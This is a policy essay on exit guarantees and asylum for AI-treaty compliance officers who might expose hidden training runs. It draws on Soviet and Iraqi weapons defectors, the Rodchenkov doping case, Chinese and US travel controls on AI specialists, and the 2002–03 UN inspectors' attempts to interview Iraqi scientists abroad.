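### What the disclosures achieved

The Soviet programme lost one institute almost immediately after Pasechnik defected. Biopreparat decided to destroy everything connected with secret work in his laboratories and make them civilian in fact as well as in name. The rest of the programme continued. American and British leaders and diplomats raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 without success, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

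They did all this in private. A former official in the first Bush administration later told Alibek that the two governments feared a public quarrel would weaken Gorbachev and endanger other arms agreements. Alibek thinks their silence gave Biopreparat two more years to develop weapons. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and agreed that September to open its military sites to visits, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

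Rodchenkov got results much faster. On 19 May 2016, WADA appointed a law professor, Richard McLaren, to investigate, according to McLaren's *The Independent Person Reports* (2018). Rodchenkov's account had appeared in the press a week earlier. McLaren's first report came out two months after his appointment, and the International Olympic Committee (IOC) set up two commissions. By November 2017 Rodchenkov was in witness protection in the United States and sending the commissions new affidavits, according to Sports Business Daily's *Russia On Brink Of PyeongChang Games Ban Following New Evidence From Rodchenkov* (2017). In December the IOC suspended Russia's Olympic committee but let some Russians compete as neutrals at the next Winter Games.

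In July 1995, Iraq admitted making germ agents but denied putting them into weapons. Within weeks of Kamel's defection, Iraqi officials admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents. They also took UNSCOM inspectors to a chicken farm stacked with crates of documents, which they blamed Kamel for hiding.

The difference seems to lie mostly in whether those who received the testimony could act on it. UNSCOM had inspectors in Iraq and was backed by economic sanctions, and the sports bodies could ban Russia from competitions. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so Pasechnik's evidence went to two governments that had other things to negotiate with Moscow. An AI officer who gets out would need a verification body with the power to act. Otherwise, a host state may decide that a trade deal matters more than the hidden training run.

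Even a truthful insider's testimony can be hard to rely on. Alibek told American intelligence that specialists from the programme had gone to Iraq and North Korea, and that both countries might have obtained anthrax and smallpox, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (2007). Leitenberg concluded that virtually no weapons knowledge or material had spread from the programme. Alibek was probably more reliable about the work he had managed himself than about where former colleagues had gone. Rodchenkov had a diary and laboratory documents to support his account, but in 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the penalties of 28 athletes because there was too little evidence against each of them individually.

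Kamel told UNSCOM that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons, which turned out to be largely true. Western officials later cited his defection as proof of what Iraq had hidden, but usually omitted his statement that the weapons had been destroyed. Other Iraqi exiles shunned him. In February 1996 he accepted a promise of pardon from Saddam and went home with his family, and gunmen killed him within days.

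### Speaking out without leaving

Vil Mirzayanov, a Soviet chemist, worked for decades at the main chemical weapons institute in Moscow and came to head the department that kept foreign intelligence from detecting what the institute made. Without leaving the country, he revealed in Russian newspapers in 1991 and 1992 that the institute had secretly developed a new class of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, and that the work was continuing while Russia negotiated a ban on chemical weapons.

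The security service arrested him in October 1992 for disclosing state secrets. He was jailed twice and had a closed trial before prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994, after protests from scientists and politicians abroad. He moved to the United States in 1995.

So an exit guarantee isn't always necessary, but Mirzayanov spoke during a few unusually open years, when Moscow newspapers were willing to print him and the Russian government cared what Washington thought. He could not have counted on the same outcome five years earlier. An AI officer whose government is secretly breaking a treaty is more likely to face something like the Soviet Union of 1985, where a refusal would never reach a newspaper. Publicity also didn't settle the technical question, since governments added the Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of controlled chemicals only in 2019.

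### Refusal, disclosure and the people missing from the record

The four officials who left all cooperated for years, then made disclosures after leaving. None refused when refusing would have kept a false statement from an international body. Alibek came closest by resigning, but the false summary about the American sites still went to the Kremlin without him. This fits the argument that signing first and leaving later is safer. It also gives some reason to expect that an exit guarantee would more reliably lead officers to come forward later than to refuse to sign.

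The pattern may partly reflect which officials become known, though. Rodchenkov could describe a decade of fraud because he had run it. A chemist who turned down the same job in 2005 would have had little to tell WADA and no reason to flee, and would not have become the subject of a film. The people with the most to reveal will nearly always be those who cooperated longest, however many others refused early on.

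Alibek's memoir describes a few quieter exits. In 1990 Vladimir Petrovsky, the deputy foreign minister who chaired the commission that answered the Americans, told the others that Karpov was taking over. "I'm free of all this now," he said. "Thank God." He may have asked to go or been lucky. During the coup of 1991, the KGB officer in charge of Biopreparat's headquarters stayed at home for two days, claiming to be ill, so that nobody could give him "stupid orders". If Alibek had stayed in Moscow and kept quiet, there would probably be no public record of either episode.

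Secrecy also hides successful departures. Britain kept Pasechnik out of public view until early 1993, more than three years after he arrived, and other governments may never have disclosed similar cases. Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (2016) says that outsiders' knowledge of the Soviet programme comes from people in its civilian part, some of whom defected while others stayed in Russia and published later. None of the military officers who ran the programme has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

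Known defections were rare. Alibek says that nobody defected from Biopreparat in the fifteen years before Pasechnik, and Leitenberg mentions only three defectors from the Soviet and Russian programme up to the end of 1993. Pasechnik put Biopreparat's workforce at 25,000, which would make the defection rate roughly one in 8,000. Most of those employees never had to lie to a foreigner and never had a chance to travel, so the rate is weak evidence of what a compliance officer with a standing offer would do.

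Others tried and failed. Nikita Kamaev, the former head of Russia's anti-doping agency, told Rodchenkov by telephone that he was writing a book about the state's doping programme. He was still in Russia when he died suddenly in February 2016, officially of a heart attack. Nobody has proved otherwise, but his book never appeared. Anyone caught while still planning would be even harder to find, since the state had every reason to keep the case quiet. Refusal looks rarer than it was because refusers are missing from the record, and the missing failures also make leaving look safer. The four men who left all got across the border, so estimating *q* from them would be a mistake.

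## Travel bans, passports and families left behind

An officer's chance of leaving the country depends mostly on the exit controls the home state set up before anyone refused to sign. The state can classify the officer's work as secret, have the employer collect passports, require permission for every trip abroad, or ban a person from leaving. It can also make sure a spouse or child stays behind whenever the officer travels. Most of these controls cover everyone in certain jobs, so a government can have them in place without suspecting anyone.

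For decades, Soviet citizens needed an exit visa to leave the country, and officials routinely refused one to people who had worked with state secrets, often years after they had changed jobs. Alexander Lerner, a leading specialist in cybernetics, applied to emigrate in 1971 and could not leave until 1988. Officials who travelled for work usually had to leave their families at home, as Pasechnik did in 1989.

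Secrecy is a convenient reason for refusing someone permission to leave the country, because only the state can say what the applicant knows and when that knowledge stops being sensitive. A 1996 Russian law limited such refusals to five years after a person's last contact with top-secret material, or ten in some cases. Under a similar rule, an officer who quit in protest could still be barred from leaving long after the company had started using the hidden model.

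### From advice to approval in China

China has tightened its controls on AI specialists in stages since early 2025. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from anonymous sources who spoke to a few news organisations, and most other coverage repeats those reports.

At the end of February 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States (summarised for Reuters by Timsina, 2025, in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*). Officials also discouraged trips to American allies unless absolutely necessary. Anyone who went had to report their plans beforehand and, on returning, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met. The authorities reportedly feared that information would leak and that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining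 chip.

China's travel warning was advice, and GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* stressed that there was no official ban. But an officer who had quietly met inspectors at a conference would have had to lie about it when they came home.

Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* cited reports from 22 March 2025 that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key staff, mainly in research and development. The article also blamed the government. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* said it was unclear who had given the order or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it covered. The Next Web's later *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dated the start of the DeepSeek controls to 2026, but the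 2025 coverage shows that they began a year earlier.

It makes little difference to an officer whether the government or the company ordered passports to be collected, because the passport is in the employer's safe either way. The distinction matters more for a treaty, because a government can deny responsibility for what it calls company policy.

In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported, citing people who asked for anonymity, that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring people in advanced AI work at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private firms to get approval before travelling overseas. China had held the passports of academics and state-company executives for years, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026), so the new part was the extension to private companies.

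Chinese authorities reportedly decide whose travel to restrict based on how important their work is to the country, not on seniority alone, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. A head of training would probably qualify for restrictions already, but a compliance officer might not, at least until a treaty made their signature important.

China's state secrets law may be one basis for these rules. It requires people in classified posts to get approval before going abroad, and restricts their travel for a period after they leave the post. The Next Web reported that the stated reason for collecting passports is that the staff could have access to state or commercial secrets. It is not publicly known whether the government has formally classified their jobs.

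### The regulation of September 2026

The evidence is much firmer for the State Council's regulation on leaving and entering China. Premier Li Qiang signed it, the government published it on 31 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. Article 4 lets the authorities stop three groups of citizens from leaving, according to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

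Someone who has served administrative detention for border or travel-document offences can face a travel ban of six months to three years. So can someone who has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests, with the ban starting the day they return. China's commerce ministry and other central departments can also ban a citizen who has broken technology export rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. Zhou (2026) noted in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that this last kind of ban has no fixed time limit.

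Officials normally have to give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge the ban. Under Article 6 they can skip the notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. A government that was hiding a training run could easily cite national security to withhold the notice, so the officer might learn of the ban only at the airport.

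*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that this already happens with other exit bans. It cites Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group, which counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing bans in 2025, ten times as many as five years earlier. That figure covers court verdicts, whereas ministries decide on the new technology bans. China does not publicise exit bans, so nobody outside the government can say how many AI specialists are under one.

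The regulation is narrower than some people feared. 宋 and 管 (2026), in *841 号令深度解读*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explain that it creates no general requirement to get permission before leaving the country. Officials cannot use it to stop someone from leaving merely because of their job or employer. Keeping employees' passports is also legally separate from imposing an exit ban, which binds border guards only after an authorised body has decided on it and notified them.

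A Chinese law in force since 2013 already let central government departments stop citizens from leaving the country if they might endanger national security and interests, so the regulation is less new than it looks. In March 2026, months before the regulation, the authorities reportedly barred the chief executive of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, from leaving while they reviewed its sale to Meta. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), an analysis from a Japanese export-control centre, concludes that the regulation gives such bans a clear legal basis.

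An officer could still fall under the technology rule fairly easily. 宋 and 管 advise companies to check whether spoken explanations, remote access and devices carried abroad count as exporting controlled technology. By that reasoning, an officer who described a training run to foreign inspectors might have exported technology illegally. The lawyers also recommend that companies screen trips by core technical staff and keep written records, so a company hiding a training run could be the first to examine the officer's travel plans.

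The rule on conduct abroad would endanger an officer who talked to inspectors and then went home. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) objected that officials can impose this kind of ban without a court, charges or a defence, and that people may learn of it only after they return.

The government gives different reasons for the rules. Its official question-and-answer text, which Zhitongcaijing (2026) carried in translation, describes citizens who travel under false pretences to take part in gambling or telephone fraud, and others who illegally transfer technology once abroad. The National Immigration Administration said the regulation would not affect ordinary tourism, family visits, study or business, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). That may well be true for nearly everyone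 who travels, but it may not hold for an officer who wants to tell foreigners about a secret training run.

### When relatives need permission too

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval before going abroad, even for short trips. 黃's summary from Taiwan, *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), adds that the measures are not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether they cover the families of everyone whose travel the state restricts. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) says two of Bloomberg's sources reported that agencies had already told several specialists to get approval for their relatives' trips. Beijing reportedly plans to add more people over time.

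All of this comes from one news report that cites anonymous sources. Article 4 of the published regulation doesn't mention relatives and applies only to people who have themselves broken a rule. If the report is right, the requirement is based on instructions the government has not published, and a family would find it hard to challenge a refusal.

The reported aim is to stop expertise and sensitive information from reaching the United States. Nothing suggests that anyone had treaty declarations in mind, but the effect on an officer would be the same. Once each relative needs permission to travel, the government never has to refuse the family outright. It can let the daughter study abroad in the autumn and the officer attend a conference in the spring, as long as they are never both away at once. Each could get permission nine times out of ten, and the whole family would still have no chance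 of leaving together.

Bloomberg suggested that controls like these may lead ambitious engineers to leave early in their careers, before the restrictions reach them. Damien Ma of the think tank Carnegie China told a newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. A government might accept the loss of these engineers. The people who stay and rise to senior posts would then be those who minded the controls least, and they may also be the least likely to refuse to sign a false declaration.

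### What the United States can do to its own citizens

US immigration officers do not routinely check the passports of people leaving the country, although airlines send passenger details to the government before international flights. Most employees of AI companies and their families can go abroad without anyone's permission.

The US government can take away a passport. Its rules also let the State Department refuse one to a person whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. Global Times cited this power when defending China's regulation. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the revocation of the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff from abroad. Agee was already outside the country when he lost his passport, as was Edward Snowden in 2013.

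An American officer would probably worry more about secrecy obligations than about being stopped from leaving. People with security clearances generally have to report personal trips abroad in advance, and disclosing national defence secrets can bring ten years in prison or more for each offence. If the government classified a hidden training run, an officer who told inspectors about it could face prosecution unless Congress had first made such disclosures legal. Unlike a Chinese officer, who might be stopped from leaving, an American officer could probably reach another country with the whole family, but might then need protection from extradition.

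The United States has occasionally stopped scientists from leaving. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket expert at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 and tried to go home. The authorities detained him for about two weeks and kept him in the country until 1955. He went on to lead China's missile programme. Qian was not an American citizen, but neither are many researchers at American AI companies. A government that feared losing an AI race could quickly bring back such measures, so an exit guarantee for American officers should probably not depend on their being allowed to leave.

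### Why the date of the offer matters more than its size

Suppose 100 officers would accept an offer, but only five can get abroad with their families before their next signature is due. If the host state doubles the offer, still only five can leave. If it instead reaches 20 more families before they are barred from travelling, 25 officers can leave.

An officer who is denied a travel permit before refusing to sign anything may lose very little, rather than the heavy loss *H* assumed earlier for a failed exit, because nobody has to know why they applied. They go back to work and sign the false declaration. Exit controls can therefore keep officers in the country without the state punishing anyone, and a treaty rule against mistreating whistleblowers would not prevent this.

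A treaty could make the problem worse, because a company's nomination of signatories would give the security services a short list of people whose passports they might want to take. It would be better if the guarantee started on the day of nomination and inspectors met the officer and the family abroad before the officer took up the post.

Officers who already live abroad with their families are the easiest to protect, because the home state can't stop them from leaving and would have to persuade them to return. A treaty could put more officers in this position by requiring each large developer to station one officer who signs its declarations at the verification body's headquarters. But the government would probably send someone loyal, and an officer living thousands of miles from the data centre may not know what is running there.

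Posting officers abroad after their terms might work better. An officer who had signed declarations at home for two years would move abroad with their family for a year, and could then safely repudiate any false ones. Inspectors would learn about a hidden training run late, perhaps after the company had finished the model. But the government would know from the start that every signatory would eventually be out of its reach, which might discourage it from asking for a false signature.

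### Free movement as a treaty term

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives people the right to leave their own country. Governments can restrict this right by law where national security makes that necessary. The UN committee that oversees the covenant said in 1999 that merely knowing state secrets is not enough reason to stop someone from leaving. China has signed but never ratified the covenant, so an AI treaty would have to contain its own promise to let people leave.

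A case from Romania shows how much such a promise might achieve. In 1985 a UN human rights body asked Dumitru Mazilu, one of its Romanian members, to write a report. When he failed to appear in Geneva in 1987, his government said he was ill, while Mazilu wrote that it would not let him travel. The International Court of Justice advised in December 1989 that UN experts like him have legal immunities even against their own government. A treaty could give signatories a similar status. But nobody had asked the court whether Romania had broken the rules. By then Mazilu had been unable to attend for more than two years, and the regime that had stopped him from leaving fell a week later.

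The terms would have to match the controls that governments actually use.

| Exit control | Possible treaty term | How a government might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the officer's work | Secrecy alone is no ground for refusing travel | Open a criminal case against the officer |
| Collecting passports | Officers and relatives keep their own, and show them to inspectors | Cancel the passports without telling the holders |
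| Approval for each trip | None needed for meetings with the verification body | Have the employer refuse leave |
| Exit bans | The government reports any ban on an officer or relative within days | Say that the officer is ill |
| Approval for relatives | The household may travel together | Put pressure on parents or siblings the treaty doesn't cover |

Regular meetings abroad would test whether a government was keeping these promises. Baker and colleagues propose visits to the verifier, and some of these could take place in a third country, with the families invited too. In 2002, the Security Council gave inspectors the power to arrange something similar for Iraqi weapons scientists. If there were ten developers, five signatories at each and three people in each household, each round would involve 150 travellers, and the expense would be small for a treaty of this importance.

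If an officer's daughter failed to appear, the inspectors could offer another date within a month and treat a second absence as they would a missing signature. An exit ban would then produce evidence against the government that imposed it. Some absences would be innocent, because people fall ill and teenagers refuse to travel with their parents, so inspectors should ask about an absence before they begin an inspection.

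Attending would also have to be safe for officers who return home. The treaty would have to make it lawful to answer inspectors' questions, and governments would have to change their export and secrecy laws to match. Otherwise an officer who told the truth in Geneva could be banned from leaving the country again because of it.

A government that intends to comply could still dislike these arrangements. China reportedly restricts these people's travel because of what they know, and the treaty would require it to send them abroad with their families several times a year, knowing they would return only if they wanted to. Sending officers who knew only about compliance would be less risky, but their signatures would be worth less. Staggering the meetings, so that no developer's signatories were all away at once, might make the loss of one or two people easier to accept. If a government still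 refused to let its signatories travel with their families, the other parties would have good reason to give those signatures very little weight.

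## The offer of asylum to Iraqi weapons scientists in 2002 and 2003

The inspection regime that the Security Council created for Iraq in November 2002 had the power to take specialists and their families abroad. The United States was then preparing for war over the weapons it believed Saddam Hussein was hiding. It wanted inspectors to question Iraqi scientists abroad, out of their government's reach, and eventually promised that those who provided information could settle in America. The inspectors left Iraq in March 2003 without interviewing anyone abroad.

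### A right to travel but nowhere to stay

Resolution 1441, which the Security Council adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, assigned weapons inspections in Iraq to UNMOVIC, the successor to UNSCOM, for missiles and biological and chemical weapons, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear work. The full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). Under paragraph 5, inspectors could interview anyone they wished, inside or outside Iraq, without Iraqi observers, and could "facilitate the travel of those interviewed and family members outside of Iraq". Another paragraph entitled them to the names of everyone who worked, or had worked, on the banned programmes.

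All this was binding on Iraq, but the resolution did not require any other country to admit the scientists. It also did not provide for asylum, residence or money. The inspectors could fly a family out of Baghdad but could not give them visas.

Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNMOVIC, said on 15 November 2002 that he understood the case for interviews abroad and that defectors had been a very important source. But he doubted that inspectors could take people out of Iraq if its government wouldn't allow it. His remarks appear in *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, part of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the war. Mail & Guardian's *US set to win battle over Iraqi scientists* (2003) reported that he also worried the government could put pressure on the extended family left behind, even if a scientist brought a spouse and children.

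According to Nadis, in *Spiriting away scientists*, the Bush administration asked UNMOVIC in early December to court defectors aggressively, and some American officials wanted it to remove weapons experts by force if they refused to go. Blix replied that his inspectors would not abduct anybody and that "we are not serving as a defection agency".

Blix had good reasons for this answer, although his critics thought him too diplomatic for the job. UNSCOM had relied on staff lent by governments, and its closeness to some of them created a strong perception that it was under American influence, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*. If its successor had become known for recruiting defectors, Iraq would have had an excuse to keep its scientists away. The UN also had no experience of resettling people, as Squassoni (2003) pointed out in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress. These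 were reasons for somebody else to run the asylum scheme, but inspectors might still have needed one.

### The bargaining over asylum

Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, was more willing to try. He planned to interview specialists inside Iraq first, work out who had the key information, and then take abroad those who agreed to go, provided they could either get asylum or return home safely. The United States could grant asylum but could not guarantee a safe return.

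In December, Blix and ElBaradei pressed the United States to guarantee asylum to any Iraqi scientists or officials they interviewed, and to their entire families, according to Gulf News' *Inspectors press U.S. on asylum for scientists*. The Bush administration was urging the inspectors to hold the interviews but declined to give a blanket assurance. The two sides discussed a compromise that would cover some key scientists if they cooperated. European governments expected the United States to take the scientists in because it was pushing for the interviews.

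The size of Iraqi families made agreement harder. Officials wondered whether Cyprus, the most likely place for the interviews, would issue 42 visas for one scientist's extended family, and whether the United States would then admit them all. A Cypriot official said that scientists and their families could come only for a short stay, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus would facilitate UN in Iraqi scientist interviews* (2002). By 10 January the Cypriot foreign minister was talking about a stay of a few days, probably in the hotel in Larnaca where the inspectors had their field office. That would be long enough for an interview, but another country would have to agree beforehand to take the family afterwards.

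That same day, American officials said the United States had promised the UN to permanently resettle Iraqi scientists who provided information on secret arms programmes. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vows to Give Asylum to Key Iraqis* reported that some family members "could" get asylum too. The Mail & Guardian compared the offer to witness protection, with new identities and a new life in America in return for evidence. Britain and other allies had offered to take some of the scientists.

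By American estimates, about 18,000 people had worked on Iraq's banned weapons, and perhaps 500 knew something significant. The administration gave the inspectors 80 to 100 names and wanted Blix to invite about two dozen scientists to Cyprus, starting as early as the following week. If each scientist had needed 42 visas for relatives, Cyprus would have had to admit about a thousand people.

Congress had meanwhile failed to put the offer into law. In the autumn of 2002, a group of senators from both parties introduced a bill to admit up to 500 Iraqi scientists and their families. Existing law allowed the US to admit 100 people of any nationality a year for their intelligence value. The bill died for procedural reasons at the end of the session. Its successor, S. 205, the Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003, would have provided visas for scientists from the weapons programmes. It was still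 a bill when Squassoni listed it on 28 March, nine days after the war began.

An administration official said the government already had several legal ways to give the scientists permanent residence. That may have been true, but a scientist in Baghdad would probably have trusted a published law more than an assurance from an unnamed official.

### The interviews in Baghdad

By the end of December, Iraq had agreed that its weapons scientists could leave the country, saying the decision was each scientist's own. UN News' *Iraq gives UN list of scientists involved in producing weapons* (2002) reported that Iraq also handed over more than 500 names, which Blix had requested on 12 December. The inspectors thought the list inadequate because it left out people Iraq had named in earlier declarations.

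In January the Iraqi general who dealt with the inspectors said the scientists could decide whether to go, but "nobody is ready to go outside for an interview". He probably could not have known this unless the government had asked the scientists, or told them what to answer.

The inspectors began by asking for private interviews inside Iraq. Blix told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that everyone UNMOVIC had asked would speak only with an Iraqi official present or at the government's monitoring directorate, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Briefed by Chief UN Weapons Experts on First 60 Days* (2003). ElBaradei reported three refusals. An IAEA press statement (2003) records that, for one of these, his team flew to the site with Iraqi officials aboard the helicopter, which probably made the promise of privacy less convincing.

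According to an IAEA (2003) statement on 28 January, UNMOVIC had requested 16 private interviews and held none. UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* put the number of requests at 13, and Blix had put it at 11 on 27 January.

Iraq had promised at talks on 19 and 20 January 2003 to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. The first took place on 6 February, two days before Blix and ElBaradei were due back in Baghdad, when a biological weapons scientist met UNMOVIC without an Iraqi official present. An adviser to Saddam announced the interview at a press conference while it was still going on, according to Dawn's *Scientist accepts private interview* (2003). Soon afterwards, UNMOVIC held two more private interviews and the IAEA held one, according to UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward*.

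UNMOVIC's *The Results In Terms Of Disarmament Have Been Very Limited So Far* (2003) records that, just before those talks, Iraq announced that three people who had refused private interviews had changed their minds. It seems more likely that the government had decided private interviews would help it at the talks than that all three had become braver at the same time. If so, agreeing to a private interview was no sign that a scientist felt free to speak.

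Acceptances became more common in March, as war approached. The final count comes from the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

| Date in 2003 | Private interviews UNMOVIC had requested | Held or accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 | 0 | United Nations |
| 28 January | 16 | 0 | IAEA |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 | UNMOVIC |
| 18 March | 54 | 14 | Arms Control Association |

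The IAEA interviewed 17 people at places it chose. At first they refused to meet without an Iraqi observer. Later they agreed to come alone but asked for a tape recording, and two eventually accepted interviews with neither an observer nor a tape, according to the Iraq Inquiry. A recording could protect scientists by letting them prove to the government that they had revealed nothing, but it would also have discouraged them from revealing anything. The IAEA still found most of the interviews a significant help in understanding Iraq's nuclear capabilities.

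Preparations for interviews abroad went on until the inspectors left. On 5 March Blix said he had asked an Arab country to host the interviews and that several countries had offered asylum, according to Fox News' *Blix*. Two days later he told the Security Council that he intended to request such interviews "shortly". The IAEA had finalized its own arrangements by the time the UN withdrew the inspectors on 18 March. Squassoni confirms that neither UNMOVIC nor the IAEA used its right to interview scientists outside Iraq.

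### Why nobody was interviewed abroad

There is no record that the inspectors formally invited any scientist to Cyprus. The Iraqi general said in January that he had received only one spoken request from a single inspector, and Blix was still planning his first requests in March. So we can't learn from this case how many scientists would have accepted asylum, but we can learn more about how long such an offer takes to organise.

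Fear is the most obvious explanation for the refusals in Baghdad. "There are a lot of scared scientists out there," an American official said in January, and it was well known that Hussein Kamel had been killed after returning to Iraq. Some observers thought that scientists would not disclose everything without a promise of asylum. But the scientists' fear doesn't explain why the inspectors took so long to ask them to leave Iraq.

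The United States made its promise about six weeks after inspections began and nearly ten weeks before they ended. That left enough time to bring at least a few people out, if a host country and the terms for relatives had been ready. The inspectors spent much of that time seeking private interviews in Baghdad and working out arrangements abroad. Washington could have made its promise in November, when it voted for the resolution, and Blix could have started looking for a host country then. I think the late start makes both partly responsible.

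The terms of the promise would also have deterred many scientists. In the earlier calculation, the officer who faced disaster if the exit failed needed at least a 96% chance of success, even with a good offer. Suppose a scientist in that position had a 97% chance of getting the family to Cyprus, and then a 90% chance that Washington would find the information good enough. The overall chance would be about 87%, so the scientist would stay at home. Nobody in Baghdad could have estimated the second figure, because they didn't know what Washington already knew.

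Most of the scientists had no hidden weapons to reveal, and those who said the weapons were gone were telling the truth on the main question. Blix told the Security Council in June 2003 that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or restarted its banned programmes, according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003). UNMOVIC later concluded that much of what Iraq had declared after 1995 was accurate.

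Some did keep things back, though. In 2004 Iraqi scientists told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, that Iraq had destroyed bulk biological agent at a site it had never declared. Many of the people the group questioned had already spoken to UN inspectors, according to the United Nations (2004). Disclosing the site earlier would have helped Iraq show what had become of the agent, which it said it wanted to prove. Fear or orders can apparently keep people quiet even about facts that would help their own government.

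Delay probably best explains why no scientists went to Cyprus, and fear best explains why so few spoke privately in Baghdad. But even if two dozen had gone in January, most would probably have disappointed US officials.

### The scientist who repeats the official line

In December, a UN inspection official described what could happen if a scientist went abroad for an interview and asked for asylum, but Washington refused because he "just repeated the official line". The inspectors might then have to send him and his family back to Iraq, knowing that they would probably be killed or harmed. Washington could not easily tell a scientist who lied out of loyalty from one who truthfully said there was nothing left to find.

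Making asylum depend on new information is unfair to the second person, and it also makes what scientists say less useful as evidence. Suppose the inspectors think there is a 50% chance that hidden weapons exist. If the weapons exist, a scientist who would know about them denies it with probability *s*. If they don't exist, the scientist always denies it. After one denial, the chance that the weapons exist is

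*s* / (1 + *s*)

Inspectors learn much more from a denial when the scientist could safely have said the opposite. In Baghdad, with relatives at risk, *s* might be 0.9, and a denial would lower the chance only from 50% to 47%. If the whole family were safe abroad and could stay whatever the scientist said, *s* might be 0.3, and the same denial would lower the chance to 23%. Five independent denials would lower it to 37% in Baghdad and about 0.2% abroad. These values of *s* are guesses, and five colleagues who had rehearsed the same story would not count as independent.

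The model also assumes that nobody makes up claims about weapons. Promising asylum only to people with secrets gives everyone else a reason to invent some. Iraq accused the United States of trying to bribe scientists into giving false evidence, and some Iraqi exiles had told Western governments false stories about weapons.

An unconditional promise of asylum would also have protected the scientists who did talk. If only informants could stay abroad, the Iraqi government would know that everyone who stayed had informed, and it could punish their relatives. Letting people who revealed nothing stay too would have made it harder for the government to identify the informants.

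The inspectors could have limited the cost of the offer by restricting it to people they chose to invite. Otherwise, thousands of people with nothing to tell might have applied just to live in America. If the inspectors had invited all 100 people on the longest version of the American list, with 42 relatives each, about 4,300 people could have come. A European diplomat said that taking in Iraqi asylum seekers would not be a major burden for the United States, which seems plausible for one-off admissions on this scale.

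It is less clear that truthful denials would have changed anyone's mind in Washington. Squassoni describes a view that if inspectors found nothing, this would show only that inspections didn't work. Someone who believed that would have set *s* close to 1 for any scientist, wherever the scientist's family was. A guarantee makes testimony more credible only to people willing to believe either answer.

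### From Iraqi scientists to AI officers

An AI treaty could avoid the delay by settling who will admit the officers before anyone needs to leave. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, claimed that with 100 green cards (American permanent residence permits) to hand out, UNSCOM could have quickly accounted for Iraq's weapons programmes. Nobody tested this, and green cards would not have got anyone out of Iraq. But they would have let inspectors make a firm offer during an interview instead of asking Washington about each family.

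The number of people to relocate should be manageable. Even with 42 relatives each, the 50 signatories in the earlier example would bring the total to about 2,150. Each officer could list their relatives with the host state on taking up the post, so that nobody has to argue during a crisis about which relatives are eligible.

The refusals in Baghdad also strengthen the case for requiring every officer to attend regular meetings abroad, so that travelling doesn't make anyone look disloyal. An early draft of Resolution 1441 said that interviews "shall" take place without Iraqi observers, while the final text said they "may". The stricter wording wouldn't have made frightened people talk, but it would have spared them from having to request or refuse privacy in front of their own government.

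The problem of asylum seekers who reveal nothing is smaller with officers who refuse to sign, because the refusal is itself a warning. But the problem returns if an officer goes to a routine meeting, says the company is complying, and then asks to stay. The host state might suspect that the officer only wanted to emigrate. It would have to decide in advance whether to admit such people. If it turned them away, other officers would learn that coming forward was safe only with proof of a violation.

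An officer's account should often be easier to check than an Iraqi scientist's. Inspectors were asking Iraqis what had happened to weapons in 1991, and Iraq had destroyed many of the records. An officer could say which data centre ran a training run and when, and inspectors could look for the chips and logs. The inspectors would have to move quickly, because a company that knew the officer had left could start deleting evidence the same day.

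Disclosure may also be easier on an AI officer's conscience than on an Iraqi scientist's. A scientist who revealed a hidden weapon might have started a war in which their own relatives could die, whereas an AI officer's disclosure would more likely lead to an inspection or sanctions. But if the treaty punished violations with an attack on the data centre, officers would have to think about the colleagues working inside it.

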